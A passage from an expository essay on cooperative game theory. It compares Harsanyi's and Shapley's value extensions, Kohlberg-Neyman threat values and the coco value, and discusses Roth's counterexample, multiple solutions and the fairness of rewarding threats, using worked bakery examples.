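Now suppose that going down costs player 1 a dollar if player 2 goes left. The difference becomes −1, so player 1 gets 2.5 and player 2 gets 3.5. The traditional worths stay the same, because player 1 can still be sure of 1 by going up and can still hold player 2 to zero by going down. The Shapley value therefore gives 3.5 to player 1 and 2.5 to player 2 in both versions, as if player 1 could go both up and down in the same conflict.

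With more players, Harsanyi set each coalition against everyone outside it. The coalition chooses the joint strategy that maximizes its own weighted total minus the outsiders' weighted total, and the outsiders try to minimize that difference. The resulting payoffs are the uᵢ(S) in the construction. Harsanyi proved that a coalition's members would all choose the same threat even if each cared only about his or her own payoff, because the threat that most improves any member's final payoff is the one that is best for this difference.

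The original procedure is laborious, but Kohlberg and Neyman found a short formula for games with transferable utility. Let δ(S) be the largest difference that S can guarantee between its own total and the outsiders' total. Average δ(S) over the coalitions of each size that contain player i, then average over the sizes. In the bakery, the worst that the partners can do to each other is refuse to work together, so δ(S) is the worth of S minus the worth of everyone else:

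| | Alone | Average over pairs | All three | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 − 6 = 6 | (30 + 18)/2 = 24 | 36 | 22 |
| B | 6 − 24 = −18 | (30 − 6)/2 = 12 | 36 | 10 |
| C | 0 − 30 = −30 | (18 − 6)/2 = 6 | 36 | 4 |

The result is the Shapley value again. It changes if B can cut A's solo profit from 12 to 6 by selling bread at a loss, at a cost of c to B. When A works alone and B and C work together, A's profit exceeds their combined profit by 12 − 6 = 6 if B does not undercut A, and by 6 − (6 − c) = c if B does. B's threat therefore has an effect only if c is less than 6, and A then gets 20 + c/3. If undercutting costs B nothing, A gets 20, as in the earlier case where the others could harm A at no cost. If it costs 2, A gets 20.67, B gets 10.67 and C gets 4.67. C gains as much as B from the threat, although only B can carry it out.

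In Shubik's example, where player 1 has to lose 1,000 to hold player 2 to zero, Harsanyi's theory gives player 2 the whole 10 instead of 5.

*Games of Threats* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2018) shows that versions of Shapley's axioms still determine a unique value for δ, although δ is not a game in the usual sense because it can be nonzero for the empty coalition. In the bakery it would be −36. The 2021 paper applies the axioms directly to the players' strategies and adds an axiom of balanced threats, under which everyone gets zero if δ(S) is zero for every coalition, including the grand coalition. Kohlberg and Neyman point out that neither Shapley's value for such situations nor Harsanyi's had a full axiomatic basis before then, because both began by turning the strategies into one number per coalition without justifying that step.

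For two players with transferable utility, Kalai and Kalai reached the same solution in *Cooperation in Two Person Games Revisited* (2013) by splitting a game into two parts. In the cooperative part, both players receive half the sum of their payoffs, so they want the same thing. In the competitive part, each receives half the difference between their own payoff and the other player's, so one player's gain is the other's loss. Each player's total is the sum of what the two parts would give them. In the costlier version of Kohlberg and Neyman's game, player 1 gets 3 from cooperation and loses 0.5 from competition. Kalai and Kalai call the result the cooperative-competitive value, or coco value. An earlier draft, *Engineering Cooperation in Two-Player Strategic Games* (2010), notes that a game with more players can be split just as easily, but that three or more people with opposed interests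 have no simple equivalent of a guaranteed result. Setting each coalition against everyone else avoids this difficulty because it leaves only two sides.

### Shapley's simpler extension

Shapley proposed another extension at a conference in 1967 and published it in 1969. It also involves finding weights. In *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, Shapley (1967) accepts an outcome only if the same weights make it both equitable and efficient. Harsanyi's and Shapley's theories differ in how they treat the smaller coalitions.

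In Shapley's method, we choose a weight for each player and suppose that the players can transfer weighted utility freely. Each coalition's worth is the largest weighted total it could reach, and we compute the ordinary Shapley value of those worths. If the players can achieve the resulting payoffs without transfers, the payoffs are a solution. Otherwise we try other weights. Like Harsanyi's method, this gives Nash's solution for two players and the Shapley value when payoffs can be transferred.

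A change to the bakery example shows where they differ. Suppose everyone can transfer money freely except when A and C work without B. B keeps the accounts, and without B, C receives only 1 for every 3 that A gives up, and the rest is lost. A and C can then reach payoffs with x_A + 3x_C = 24, where x_C is not negative. The full group can still transfer money one for one, so the weights are equal.

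Under Harsanyi's method, A and C must receive equal dividends from their pair. Each gets 3, because (12 + 3) + 3 × 3 = 24. The final payments are A 21, B 12 and C 3. Under Shapley's method, the pair is still worth 24, its largest possible total, and the payments remain 22, 10 and 4, though A and C can reach that total only if C gets nothing. Harsanyi's answer seems better here because B's bookkeeping saves the others money, and B should be able to charge for it.

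Salamanca (2018), in *A Generalization of the Harsanyi NTU Value to Games with Incomplete Information*, describes this kind of difference as a question of which threats are credible. Shapley's theory requires equity only in the grand coalition, while Harsanyi's requires it in every coalition that might form. Salamanca also notes that economists have used Shapley's version more often because it is easier to calculate.

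The axioms don't settle the choice between Harsanyi's solution and Shapley's. Aumann characterised Shapley's solution by combining axioms for the Shapley value with Nash's. The outcome must be efficient and independent of utility scales and irrelevant alternatives, and in a unanimity game the members of the coalition must share equally. Additivity is required only when the solutions of two games add up to an efficient outcome of the combined game, in which case that outcome must also be a solution of the combined game.

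The condition is necessary because two efficient outcomes can add up to an inefficient one when the players trade off utility at different rates in the two games. Aumann also has to assume that the grand coalition's frontier has no corners. Suppose two players can reach any payoffs with x + y ≤ 6 and x + 2y ≤ 8, and get zero if they disagree. Their solution is 4 and 2, at the corner where the two limits meet. Now add a second game in which they can transfer money but have nothing to divide. In the combined game, they can split 6 freely, and the solution is 3 and 3. The outcome of 4 and 2 is also efficient in this game, so the axiom would wrongly require it to be a solution.

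Hart (1985), in *An Axiomatization of Harsanyi's Nontransferable Utility Solution*, then characterised Harsanyi's solution with axioms that look identical to Aumann's. But Aumann's axioms apply to the payoffs in the grand coalition, while Hart's apply to the payoffs that every coalition would give its members if it formed. Someone who accepts all the axioms must still decide whether a solution should include payoffs for coalitions that never form.

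Economists also test whether a value agrees with market prices when there are very many traders. Harsanyi's solution can fail this test. Hart and Mas-Colell (1996), in *Harsanyi Values of Large Economies*, construct an economy with exactly one competitive equilibrium, and none of the economy's Harsanyi solutions matches that equilibrium. Small changes to the economy don't remove the mismatch.

### Roth's game

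*Values for Games without Sidepayments* (Roth, 1980) started the sharpest dispute over these theories by presenting examples where both gave results that Roth found highly counterintuitive. In one example, three players can earn something only by working in pairs. If players 1 and 2 work together, they get 1/2 each. If either works with player 3 instead, player 3 gets 1 − p and the other gets p, where p is less than 1/2. All three can also agree on a lottery over which pair works together.

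Players 1 and 2 both do best by working together, and they can do so without player 3's agreement. Roth therefore argued that players 1 and 2 should get 1/2 each and player 3 should get 0.

In Shapley's solution all three players get 1/3, whatever p is, because the weights are equal and every pair has a total of 1 in the imaginary currency. This holds even though player 3 would have to hand over most of that total to make the offer attractive, and has no means of doing so.

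Harsanyi's solution depends on p. Players 1 and 2 get dividends of 1/2 each from their pair. In a pair with player 3, equal dividends can be no larger than p, so both members get p. The dividends from the three pairs total 1 + 4p, which is 4p more than the three players can share, so each player gives back 4p/3. This leaves players 1 and 2 with 1/2 − p/3 each and player 3 with 2p/3.

| p | Players 1 and 2, Harsanyi | Player 3, Harsanyi | Player 3, Shapley |
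|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.33 |

Hart (1985), in *Nontransferable Utility Games and Markets*, calculated Harsanyi's solution for Roth's example and a related one by Wayne Shafer, and concluded that the difficulties "disappear". That conclusion is fair for small p, when player 3 has almost nothing to offer. But when p is 0.25, player 3 still gets 1/6, although Roth's argument for giving player 3 zero is unchanged.

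Myerson defended the 1/6 by considering what happens if player 2 stops talking to player 3 while player 1 can still talk to both. Under Myerson's fairness rule, player 2 then gets only 1/4, compared with 5/12 when everyone talks. So neither player 1 nor player 2 wants to be the first to stop talking to player 3.

The defence has two weak points. First, players 1 and 2 would get 1/2 each if they both broke off relations with player 3, so they have good reason to agree to do so, and cooperative game theory normally assumes that players can make binding agreements. Second, the calculation requires player 3 to waste a large payoff. In a pair with player 1, player 3 accepts 1/4, although taking 3/4 would not reduce player 1's payoff. Myerson replies that nothing would be wasted if player 3's sacrifice gave player 1 even a tiny gain, because the equal division would then be efficient and the payoffs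 would hardly change. This answers the technical objection, but it is hard to believe that player 3 would give up 1/2 to give player 1 almost nothing. Roth's prediction is more convincing whenever players 1 and 2 can meet in private and commit themselves.

Most of the later argument was about Shapley's solution. Aumann's *On the Non-Transferable Utility Value* (1985) responded to the examples, and Roth (1986) and Aumann (1986) continued the exchange under the same title. Harsanyi (1980) had already conceded, in *Comments on Roth's Paper, "Values for Games without Side Payments"*, that cooperative theories in general have such problems, and recommended instead modelling the bargaining itself as a game of separate moves.

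Hart and Mas-Colell (1996) later applied the method Harsanyi recommended, using the kind of offer procedure that gives the bakery partners 22, 10 and 4 on average. They found that without transfers it leads to the consistent value of Michael Maschler and Guillermo Owen, rather than to Harsanyi's solution or Shapley's. The consistent value also agrees with Nash's solution for pure bargaining and with the Shapley value when payoffs can be transferred. Every variation they considered that gives the Shapley value with transfers leads to the consistent value without them. This is awkward for Harsanyi, because the method he recommended supports a different solution from his own.

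### More than one solution

Harsanyi's solution is unique for two players and for games with transferable utility. With three or more players and no transfers, there may be several. Suppose that players 1 and 2 can earn nothing without player 3. When either works with player 3 alone, that player can get up to 6 and player 3 up to 12. All three together can reach any payoffs that satisfy both

2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 30 and x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ ≤ 30.

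Try weights of 2, 1 and 1:

| Coalition | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 6 | | 12 |
| 2 and 3 | | 6 | 6 |
| All three | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| Total | 5 | 4 | 16 |

This is a solution because the weighted dividends are equal in each coalition and the weighted total, 2 × 5 + 4 + 16 = 30, is the most that the first limit allows. Players 1 and 2 have symmetric roles in the game, so swapping their weights and payoffs gives a second solution, with payoffs of 4, 5 and 16. A third solution gives players 1 and 2 about 4.67 each.

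The full group's negative dividend causes this. When players divide a gain, a higher weight gives a player fewer units, which is why the weights in the earlier table corrected themselves. When they divide a loss, a player with a higher weight loses fewer units. A higher weight on player 1 therefore puts player 1 ahead of player 2, at a point where the frontier calls for a higher weight on player 1, so the advantage persists.

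Aumann sees nothing wrong with a theory that allows several answers. Civil law also contains overlapping principles, and different courts reach different verdicts in identical cases, yet he calls the law "multi-valued, not incoherent". This view is reasonable for an arbitrator, who can pick one solution and give reasons, but less helpful for someone who wants to know what a place in the game is worth before playing.

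A game may also have no solution. The usual proofs that one exists assume, among other things, that players can always discard utility. Salamanca shows that this assumption is no longer harmless when players have private information, because being able to discard utility can change whether they tell the truth. He gives an example in which the extended version of Harsanyi's solution doesn't exist.

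### Paying people for the harm they could do

Under Harsanyi's theory, B earns an extra 0.67 for being able to ruin A's bread sales at a cost of 2, even though B never has to do it. Critics object that such a rule encourages people to look for nastier threats, as long as each one hurts the other side more than its maker. B would spend up to 0.67 preparing to sell bread at a loss, and that money would produce nothing.

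One reply is that the calculation already accounts for ordinary decency. If B would hate to ruin A, c should include that distress as well as the lost money. Once c reaches 6, the threat has no effect and A gets 22. Another reply is that moral rules are themselves agreements, and the calculation feels ugly because it is based on a hypothetical all-out conflict in which those agreements don't exist. Even if both replies are right, A has no protection from a partner without scruples, and the theory favours such a partner.

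This may be a strength when the value is used as a forecast. Kohlberg and Neyman use their value to estimate what an official's power to grant building permits is worth. In the simplest case, a permit is worth 12 to a developer and nothing to the official, who loses nothing by refusing it. If talks fail, the difference between their payoffs is zero, so the value gives each of them 6. Six is a plausible guess at the bribe, but few people would call it the official's fair share. If the law let the developer build without the official's signature, the official would get nothing.
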